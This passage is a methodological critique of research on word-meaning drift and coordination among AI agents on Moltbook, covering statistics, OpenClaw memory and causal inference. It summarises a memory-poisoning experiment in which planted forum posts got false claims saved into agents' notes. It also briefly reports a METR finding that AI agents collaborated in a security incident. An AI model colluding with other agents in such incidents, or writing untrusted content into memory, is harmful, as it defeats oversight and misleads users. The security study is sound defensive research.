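Moltbook's drift was about twice that of either human forum, and subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference. All 20 submolts drifted more than any of the eight subreddits, including the four that Lin and colleagues had chosen to match Moltbook's topics.

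Some of the difference is probably noise. When the researchers shuffled each forum's text in time and measured drift again, they got 0.101 on Moltbook and 0.017 on PTT. Their description of the shuffling is ambiguous, but if it mixed text from different weeks, these figures are the drift to expect when no meaning changes. Subtracting them leaves about 0.125 for Moltbook and 0.094 for PTT, so Moltbook's drift would be a third higher than PTT's rather than twice as high.

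A second method, which compares individual uses of a word in their sentences, put the three forums in the same order, but Moltbook scored only 15% higher than Reddit. The two methods' rankings of which words had changed most were also barely correlated, at about 0.1 on both English-language forums.

The result for neighbour overlap is even weaker. When Lin and colleagues measured the subreddits one at a time, seven of the eight had less overlap than Moltbook as a whole. Combining the subreddits had raised their score, so the score seems to depend heavily on how much text is measured.

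The two example words don't fit the argument well either. Lin and colleagues write that "crustafarian" dissolved from the forum's own cult vocabulary into mainstream religious language, but the word had mainstream religious neighbours from the start. In their full results, its five nearest neighbours were "devout", "gospel", "scripture", "crustafarianism" and "temple" in the first week, and "moltatholic", "scripture", "exegesis", "devout" and "taoism" in the last. "Devout" and "scripture" appear in both lists.

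"Moltspay" drifted only 0.73 times as much as the average word on Moltbook, although it supposedly moved from payments to unrelated programming tools. Its last neighbours include "cli", short for command-line interface, and "npmjs", a site where programmers publish software. If agents first discussed what the service did and later how to install it, the name's neighbours would change without any change in its meaning.

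On PTT, the neighbours of an insult that translates as "disgusting-man" changed in a similar way, from "weirdo", "woman-hater" and "lecher" to "pervert", "slur-pig" and "chauvinist", but the researchers describe this as the meaning becoming narrower. Without a rule fixed in advance, it is hard to say why this change counts as refinement and the change in "crustafarian" counts as dissolution.

### What the autocorrelation can show

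Eight weeks give seven drifts for each word and therefore six pairs of successive drifts, although Lin and colleagues count seven pairs. Six pairs are far too few to estimate one word's correlation. Averaging over 199 words helps less than it would if the words were independent, because a wave of spam in one week could change the drifts of most words at once. The researchers computed their confidence intervals by resampling words, so the intervals don't reflect the uncertainty from having only eight weeks.

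Successive drifts can also be correlated when past word use in a forum has no effect on later use. The drift from week 1 to week 2 and the drift from week 2 to week 3 both involve week 2, so if a word's use happened to be unusual that week, both drifts will be large.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let a word's position in three successive weeks be x₁, x₂ and x₃, independent Gaussian values with a variance of 1, and measure drift by squared distance. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃ each have a variance of 2. Their covariance is −1, because x₂ enters them with opposite signs, so their correlation is −1/2. For Gaussian values with a mean of zero, the correlation between the squares is the square of the correlation:

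corr((x₁ − x₂)², (x₂ − x₃)²) = (−1/2)² = 1/4

Squared distance is a reasonable choice because, for vectors of length 1, it is twice the cosine distance. A forum where each week's usage was independent of the last could therefore have an autocorrelation of 0.25 over a long period, higher than Moltbook's 0.167.

Shorter series lower the autocorrelation estimate. When Lin and colleagues cut the long PTT and Reddit series into eight-week windows, the average autocorrelation fell to 0.039 for PTT and 0.021 for Reddit, both below Moltbook's 0.167. They cite the gap between Reddit and Moltbook in this test as evidence of a real difference, but the gap is in the opposite direction to their argument. Reddit's 0.021 is also hard to reconcile with its main result of 0.313, which comes from an eight-week window too.

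The permutation test is more informative than the raw values. It shuffles the order of the weeks and recalculates the correlation, so the shuffled series have the same length as the real one and their successive drifts also share a week. On Moltbook, 41% of the shuffled series had a correlation at least as high as the real one, so the test detected no dependence on the order of the weeks. On Reddit, fewer than one in a thousand did. Correlations for single submolts ranged from 0.216 to 0.420, and four were above Reddit's 0.313, but none differed significantly from those of its own shuffled series.

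### A human forum of the same age

Reddit's large communities had years to settle their vocabulary, while Moltbook had existed for only the eight weeks studied. To check whether age explains the difference, Lin and colleagues analysed the first eight weeks of r/vibecoding, a subreddit that opened in February 2025. Its autocorrelation was only 0.082 but statistically significant (p < 0.001). They conclude that Moltbook's age alone probably doesn't explain its result.

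A significant result for one forum and a non-significant result for the other doesn't show that the forums differ significantly from each other. Moltbook's autocorrelation was the higher of the two. A proper test would measure how far each forum's autocorrelation exceeds that of its own shuffled series, then check whether those two amounts differ by more than chance.

The subreddit's significant result may also have little to do with meaning. Its traffic grew from 25 documents in the first week to 644 in the sixth, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this growth inflated the subreddit's drift. If growth made drift rise or fall steadily, each week's drift would resemble the next week's. Shuffling the weeks would remove that pattern, so the real order would look significant even if no word's meaning depended on its past.

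Even a sound estimate of autocorrelation would be hard to interpret as memory, because it compares how far a word moves and ignores where it goes. A word whose drift is 0.4 for three weeks and 0.1 for the next four has an autocorrelation of 0.71, although its meaning may have changed greatly. A word with a perfectly fixed meaning would show only random drifts and could score near zero in an eight-week series, so the best-established conventions might appear to have no memory.

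The words that drift most also differ between the forums. Of the 20 PTT words with the highest drift, 16 are grammatical words such as "or" and "therefore". The top 20 on Moltbook include "br", "tl", "id" and "iv", some of which are probably fragments of formatting or abbreviations.

These measures also don't compare one agent with another, because each week's vector is an average over everyone who used the word. The average would be stable if half the agents always used "ghost edit" in one sense and half in the other. Drift would be high if all of them moved together to a new sense, even though they agreed throughout. A researcher could test whether agents share a meaning by showing them the same set of file changes and asking which ones are ghost edits.

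### Would agents without memory drift more?

Lin and colleagues suggest that Moltbook's meanings are unstable because agents generate each message from fixed weights, with no lasting memory of earlier exchanges. But fixed weights should make the meanings of ordinary words more stable. If the same models wrote under the same instructions every week and remembered nothing, they would use "scripture" in much the same way, and its vectors would differ from week to week only by chance. High drift would then have to come from something that changed, such as the subjects discussed, the active agents, their instructions or their models.

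Results from Chirper, another forum for agents, are also evidence against fixed weights being the main cause. Chirper's agents ran on ChatGPT in 2023, and the forum's drift over six weeks was 0.135, much closer to Reddit's 0.120 than to Moltbook's 0.226.

The explanation is more plausible for words that were not in the models' training data. An agent that starts with an empty context window has to infer the meaning of "moltspay" from the thread it is reading. Whether this happens on Moltbook depends on what its agents carry over between visits.

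### What Moltbook agents remember

Researchers disagree about how much agents remember between sessions when they run on OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook agents. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected OpenClaw in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* and concluded that individual agents lack persistent social memory. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) instead describes OpenClaw as accumulating interaction history across sessions. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) takes the middle position that optional memory files give an agent lasting context, but usually not a full record of what it has read.

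The disagreement is partly about what counts as memory. A forensic study of OpenClaw, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (2026), found full session transcripts on disk, but a transcript affects an agent's next post only if some of it returns to the context window.

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes two main kinds of notes. A file called MEMORY.md holds long-term facts and decisions, and the software loads it at the start of each session. Daily notes hold more detail, and the agent can search them. Before summarising a long conversation to save space, the software prompts the agent to record anything important.

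Lin and colleagues' data come from the forum's first weeks. OpenClaw has changed since then, but it already had long-term notes, daily logs and the prompt to save. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which tested agents on OpenClaw at about that time, reports that continuity between sessions was "fairly unreliable" in practice.

An agent can also remember a thread for hours without writing a note. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the scheduled checks that can take an agent to Moltbook run by default in its main session, where it also talks with its owner. What it reads on Moltbook can stay in the context window until the software trims it, summarises it or starts a new session. If the owner chooses a fresh session for every check instead, the conversation history doesn't carry over.

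The best evidence on whether forum posts reach an agent's notes comes from a security experiment in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the January 2026 version of OpenClaw on a private copy of Moltbook and planted posts containing false claims. After an agent had read a planted post and done some unrelated tasks, its user either asked it to save what it had learned or said nothing about saving. The researchers then checked the agent's long-term notes.

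| User's request | Claim saved after reading only the planted post | Claim saved after browsing 20 posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint | 26.7% | 8.9% |
| An explicit request to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 28.9% |

Agents therefore rarely carried a particular claim from the forum into their notes unless someone prompted them. The zeros don't prove that this never happens, since each condition had only about 45 runs, judging by the percentages. If an agent visited every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, and each visit had a 1% chance of leaving a note about some new word, the chance of at least one such note in a day would be 38%. All the agents also ran on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and an agent may treat a new word differently from a factual claim.

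The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from Moltbook's joining instructions that told agents to record the time of their last visit. This record would keep them to a schedule but not preserve what any word meant.

Agents running newer versions of OpenClaw may be less likely to keep lasting notes from a forum. A background process now selects material for the long-term file and excludes anything from untrusted sources, which presumably include posts by strangers. The agent can still write such material into its daily notes.

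### What stored notes would change

If an agent's long-term file contains the line "A ghost edit is a change to an outdated copy of a file," the agent is likely to keep that meaning after the thread where it learned the term has left its context window, so its use of the term depends on its past.

Such a note would stabilise one agent's usage, but not necessarily the forum's. If another agent's file defined a ghost edit as a change that nobody logged, the notes would preserve the disagreement. Without notes, both agents might have taken the meaning from the latest thread and agreed by accident. Private notes would produce a shared meaning only if agents noticed misunderstandings and revised their definitions.

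Like private notes, a widely read post that defines "ghost edit" could keep the term's meaning stable for every agent that loads it. Recent posts can similarly keep a word in use after agents have forgotten it.

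## Telling coordination apart from other causes of similar language

A narrowing vocabulary, recurring phrases or a settled topic is evidence of coordination only if it is more common in populations that coordinate than in populations that don't. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a finding in coordinated populations by its probability in all others. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is not evidence for or against coordination.

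### What a signal is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a finding on the odds of coordination:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of agent populations coordinate, and that similarity in language rises in 90% of those populations and 60% of the others. The odds of coordination start at 1 to 19. A rise is 1.5 times as likely in a coordinated population, so seeing one changes the odds to 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%. The rise is very weak evidence of coordination, even though it occurs in nearly every coordinated population, because it is also common in the others.

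Now suppose that another test is positive in 80% of coordinated populations and 5% of the others. It misses more coordinated populations than the similarity score does, but it rarely gives a false alarm. Its likelihood ratio is 16, so a positive result raises the probability of coordination from 5% to about 46%. Slightly more than half of its positive results would still be false alarms.

When all three signals appear, their ratios can be multiplied only if the signals are independent within each group of populations, and they aren't. A phrase that recurs in every message also lowers lexical diversity, and agents that keep to one subject reuse its words. With a ratio of 1.5 for each signal, multiplying gives about 3.4 and a probability of 15%. If the three signals always occur together, however, the second and third add no information and the probability stays at 7%.

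The 60% is also an average over different kinds of populations. Suppose half of the uncoordinated populations run on a single model and show the signal 90% of the time, while the other half run on several models and show it 30% of the time. For a population known to run on one model, the ratio is then 90/90, or 1, so the signal doesn't change the probability of coordination. For a population known to run on several models, the ratio is 3, and the probability rises to about 14%. Finding out which models the agents run on may therefore help more than measuring their similarity more precisely.

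Real rates are hard to obtain because they require groups already known to be coordinated or not. Researchers who detect campaigns from similar text could use lists of exposed accounts. For agents, the most reliable source is an experiment in which the researchers control whether the agents have a reason to match each other's language.

### Influence and similarity in network records

Most evidence from real forums is a record of who wrote what and who replied to whom. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that researchers cannot use such records alone to separate influence from homophily (the tendency of similar people to form ties) if hidden traits affect both whom people connect with and how they behave.

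In their example, Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian jumps too. Ian may have followed Joey. Or both may enjoy thrills, which led them to become friends through a shared fondness for roller coasters and also makes them jump off bridges. Or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him, but an observer who can only watch sees two friends jump in all three cases.

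The proof carries over to agents easily. Suppose agent Q often comments on agent P's posts, and both have hidden system prompts.

1. P's writing last week is a clue to P's prompt.
2. Because Q chose to comment on P, P's prompt is a clue to Q's prompt.
3. Q's prompt affects Q's writing this week.

P's writing last week therefore helps to predict Q's writing this week, even if Q has never taken a word from P.

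Adjusting for how similar P and Q were at the start doesn't remove the problem. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have forced both to give up running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee gains weight months later. The injuries explain both the friendship and the weight gain, even though Lee seems to have followed Pat. Similarly, one agent could appear to copy another's move to sensor calibration if both had instructions to turn to it once the heating in their greenhouses worked, and one greenhouse got its heating repaired first.

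The direction of a tie doesn't reliably reveal influence either. Some researchers had argued that if Q follows P but P doesn't follow Q, a stronger association from P to Q must come from influence. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had no influence on one another. In about 77% of them, the association was stronger in the direction that influence would predict, where an unbiased test would give about 50%.

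Copying between agents can also be mistaken for a common source. In another simulation, people of two types began with random choices and then copied random neighbours, who were mostly of their own type. Over time the choice became associated with the type, and in one run the association later reversed. So if agents on one model mostly read one another, a word can become typical of that model even if the model had no initial tendency to use it. An investigator who found the word only among those agents would probably wrongly attribute it to the model they share.

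### What breaks the tie

An investigator can separate influence from homophily by observing either all the traits that affect behaviour or all the traits that affect ties. Shalizi and Thomas call this Utopian for people, but it is more feasible for agents, because their models, system prompts and stored notes exist as files. An operator could archive these files along with every request that an owner makes. The public archive of Moltbook lacks the system prompts, so the difficulty of separating the two applies in full to Feng and colleagues' claim that hostility spreads within its threads. Agents with quarrelsome instructions may simply choose quarrelsome threads.

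Another way is to compare with somebody who is just as similar but could not have had any influence, an idea Shalizi and Thomas credit to Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis. For agents, a software failure could provide the comparison. If some of the posts that Q's software requested never loaded, any resemblance between those posts and Q's later writing cannot come from reading them. Q's writing would suggest influence only if it resembled the posts that did load more closely.

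Shalizi and Thomas also propose splitting a network's members into two random halves and testing whether one half's past helps to predict the other half's present, beyond what the other half's own past predicts. Averaged over many splits, it should help only if there is influence, because a random split ignores who chose to connect with whom. The test may rarely detect influence that exists, and it assumes that no outside event affects both halves. A news story that agents discuss for several days could therefore produce a positive result even without influence. Li, Li and Zhou name shared news as a likely reason why an agent's later posts might resemble one it had commented on.

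Later work has shown that researchers can sometimes infer the hidden traits from the network. Shalizi and McFowland (2016) proved in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* that if ties form according to either of two standard models, the overall pattern of ties contains enough information about the traits to allow unbiased estimates of influence, provided that the separate effects on behaviour add together. Um (2024) extended the approach in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* to several networks at once and to influence that doesn't grow in proportion to exposure, and applied it to teachers who ask one another for advice.

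These methods are only as good as their model of how ties form. Teachers presumably have reasons connected with their work and beliefs for choosing which colleagues to ask for advice. But if an agent comments on whatever is newest when its timer wakes it, its ties carry almost no information about its system prompt, so these methods may recover little about the prompt from them.

### Predictions of each explanation

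Experiments avoid much of this difficulty. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Agents write in isolation | Independent runs | Random exposure to peers' posts | Members who stay throughout | Matching stops paying | A minority uses another word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common source or shared topic | Still alike | Same result | No effect | No rise in similarity | No change | Does not spread |
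| Self-repetition | Each keeps its own habits | Habits may differ | No effect | Each resembles its own past | No change | Does not spread |
| Sorting | Still alike | Similar agents gather again | No effect | No rise | No change | Does not spread |
| Central direction | Still alike | Same if the instructions are | No effect | Changes with the instructions | No change | Does not spread |
| Adaptation without a joint aim | Less alike | Results may differ | More alike | Rise, perhaps brief | No change | May spread |
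| Coordination by matching | Less alike, unless one option stands out | Results may differ | More alike | Rise until they agree | Less alike | May spread |

The last two rows differ clearly only when agents no longer benefit from matching each other's language. The other five tests can show that agents adopt one another's language, but not why.

Isolated agents can either stay silent or write alone, and these are different controls. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) used both in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. Eight copies of a model received private briefs about a public budget and talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, they answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire. The researchers added up how far each agent's scores moved on five traits. In two scenarios, the total was 0.92 and 0.91 points higher for agents that talked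 than for agents that had the same briefs and did nothing.

But agents that wrote alone, with the same number of model calls, also moved 0.69 and 0.71 points further than the idle ones. About three quarters of the apparent effect of conversation therefore occurred without a partner. The remaining differences, 0.23 and 0.20, were not statistically significant. An investigator who used only the idle agents as a control would have wrongly attributed the whole effect to peer influence. The single-model control in the closed conversations showed the same risk.

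For independent runs, the difficulty is how to count. Agents that have read one another's posts are not separate pieces of evidence, and Ogburn gives a formula for the loss. If every pair among n agents has the same correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 9.9. Adding another 9,000 agents raises it only to just under 10. Zheng and colleagues go further and recommend counting each interacting population as one observation. This is sensible because all members of a population share one history, although the experiment by Zheng and colleagues leaves some doubt about how much of the change came from interaction.

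*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) repeats an experiment in which 50 agents with no set goal can contact anyone on three simulated platforms. In every run, broad communication narrowed to a small set of lasting pairs. This consistency shows that the result wasn't a fluke of one run, but it doesn't show why the agents narrowed their contacts. Agents settling on different words in different runs would be better evidence that they influence each other, although a collective bias toward one word can hide that influence.

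The second step of the proof about P and Q fails when exposure is random, because Q no longer chooses what it reads. Usman and Williamson did not randomise what agents read, but their matched trials with and without a feed had the same advantage, because the software, not the agents, determined which posts appeared. A good experiment also gives some agents irrelevant text of similar length, since any extra text in the context window might change what they write. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, the effect of peers' answers disappeared when Wikipedia text replaced them. However, the messages from peers also contained the agent's own earlier answer, and the score measured how far an agent moved from that answer after blending it with its peers'. Some of the effect may therefore come from agents staying consistent with themselves, and a further group that saw only their own earlier answers would have shown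 how much.

Following members who stay can separate sorting from gradual adaptation, which is why the flat trends among long-standing Moltbook agents matter.

A more direct test is to insert a committed minority, as in *Indirect tipping* (2026) and the earlier naming games with language models. If ordinary agents abandon their own word, the minority must have influenced them, but copying alone would produce the same result.

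### Changing what agents gain

An experimenter can test whether agents aim to match by separately varying whether they can read one another and whether they gain by matching. The invented results below give the share of agent pairs that use the same word.

| | Cannot read one another | Can read one another |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching | 30% | 50% |
| Reward for matching | 40% | 85% |

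Without a reward for agreeing, reading one another's output raises agreement among agents by 20 percentage points. This is adaptation, because the agents gain nothing by matching. With a reward, reading raises agreement by 45 points. The additional 25 points depend on the agents' aim of matching, so they are evidence of coordination. The reward also raises agreement by 10 points among agents that cannot read one another. These agents may be coordinating without communication, by picking the option that stands out because they expect others to do the same.

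The experiment needs the agents that cannot read one another because a reward has to appear in the prompt, and any change to the prompt can change a model's choice of words. If the experimenter compared only the two groups that can read one another, the 35-point difference would include this effect. A third condition that rewards mismatches, as in Bin Tareaf's experiments with small models, would be a stricter test, because agents that only copy would keep matching even when it lowered their reward.

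Agents may keep using a shared term out of habit after the incentive to match is gone, which can hide the incentive's effect. Suppose ten agents already call a fault "ghost edit" and their operator installs software that translates every label automatically. The agents no longer need to match, but the old messages in their context windows may keep the term in use for weeks. It would be better to introduce a new kind of fault after the change and see whether the agents still agree on a name for it.

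Outsiders can't change agents' incentives on a public forum, but they can look for signs that agents are penalized for departing from a convention. Feng and colleagues report that agents on Moltbook object when others break a community's norms, even across community boundaries. Such corrections are better evidence of coordination than frequent use of a term, particularly if they concern an arbitrary choice and the corrected agent changes its wording. They are still weak evidence, because models have learned from human forums where such complaints are routine.

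When no experiment is possible, Shalizi and Thomas suggest another approach, based on the neutral models that biologists use to test claims of evolutionary adaptation. Those models include every relevant process except natural selection. A neutral model of a forum would have the same agents, topics and traffic, and would let agents copy what they read without trying to match each other. If agents in the real forum settled on shared terms much faster than those in the model, or abandoned rival terms more thoroughly, copying alone would be a less convincing explanation. The comparison is only as reliable as the model's copying rates, which would have to come from experiments.

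### Coordination without similar language

All the tests so far look for similar language, but agents that divide work may come to use different words. Suppose two agents each write half about tests and half about documentation, using the same words equally often, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is 0. They then agree that one will do all the testing and the other all the documentation. If 40% of each agent's words are still common ones that both use equally often, and they share none of the rest, the divergence rises to 0.6. In a test for convergence, this rise would wrongly count as evidence against coordination.

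Such cases can turn a sign of coordination into evidence against it. In the first invented example, similarity rose in 90% of coordinated populations. If half of these populations divide work instead, and similarity rises in only 10% of that half, the rate across all coordinated populations falls to 50%. The rate for uncoordinated populations is 60%, so a rise in similarity now lowers the probability of coordination from 5% to about 4%.

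In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied a game that agents can win only if they don't all guess the same number. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or learn the size of the group. They are told only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 73 and all ten agents always guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so it alternates between 70 and 80 and never reaches the target. The group would win if seven agents guessed 7 and three guessed 8.

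Giving agents different personas produced lasting differences between them. When the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement one another in ways that served the goal. Riedl used two shuffles of the data to check that the agents' behaviour fitted together. One swapped the agents' identities, which destroys stable roles. The other shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserves that agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the other agents. A result that remains after the second shuffle does not depend on agents responding to a common situation at the same moments.

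Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the general idea behind these measurements. The information that two agents' behaviour, A and B, gives about an outcome Y has four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Perfectly synchronised agents can supply only redundant information. In Riedl's game, neither kind alone predicted success, and groups did better only when they had both a common direction and complementary roles.

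Synergy does not measure coordination, though. Suppose a job succeeds if exactly one of two agents takes it, and each agent decides by tossing a fair coin. Neither choice alone predicts success, but the two together determine it, so there is one bit of synergy between agents that are not coordinating. If they learn to take turns perfectly, the job always succeeds, so no uncertainty about the outcome remains and the synergy falls to zero. Riedl partly avoids this problem by measuring how well agents' present guesses predict their next ones, and by comparing the results with shuffled data.

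Removing an agent is a more practical way to test whether agents divided the work between themselves. If the testing agent goes offline and the documentation agent starts to write tests, its choice of work depended on what the testing agent was doing. If it keeps writing documentation as before, the two may only have been following separate instructions from their operator.

Some coordination doesn't show up in word counts. For example, two agents that share a file might write "taking it" before each edit and "done" afterwards. They are coordinating if each waits for the other's "done" before editing. If neither waits, they may overwrite each other's work, but the log will contain the same words in the same numbers. The two cases can be told apart only by the order of the messages or by damage to the file.

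Records of what agents did are often more useful for identifying coordination than more of their text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, established in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents collaborated in the Hugging Face security incident. The evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This record was still missing a small part of the relevant communication, and it was so large that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
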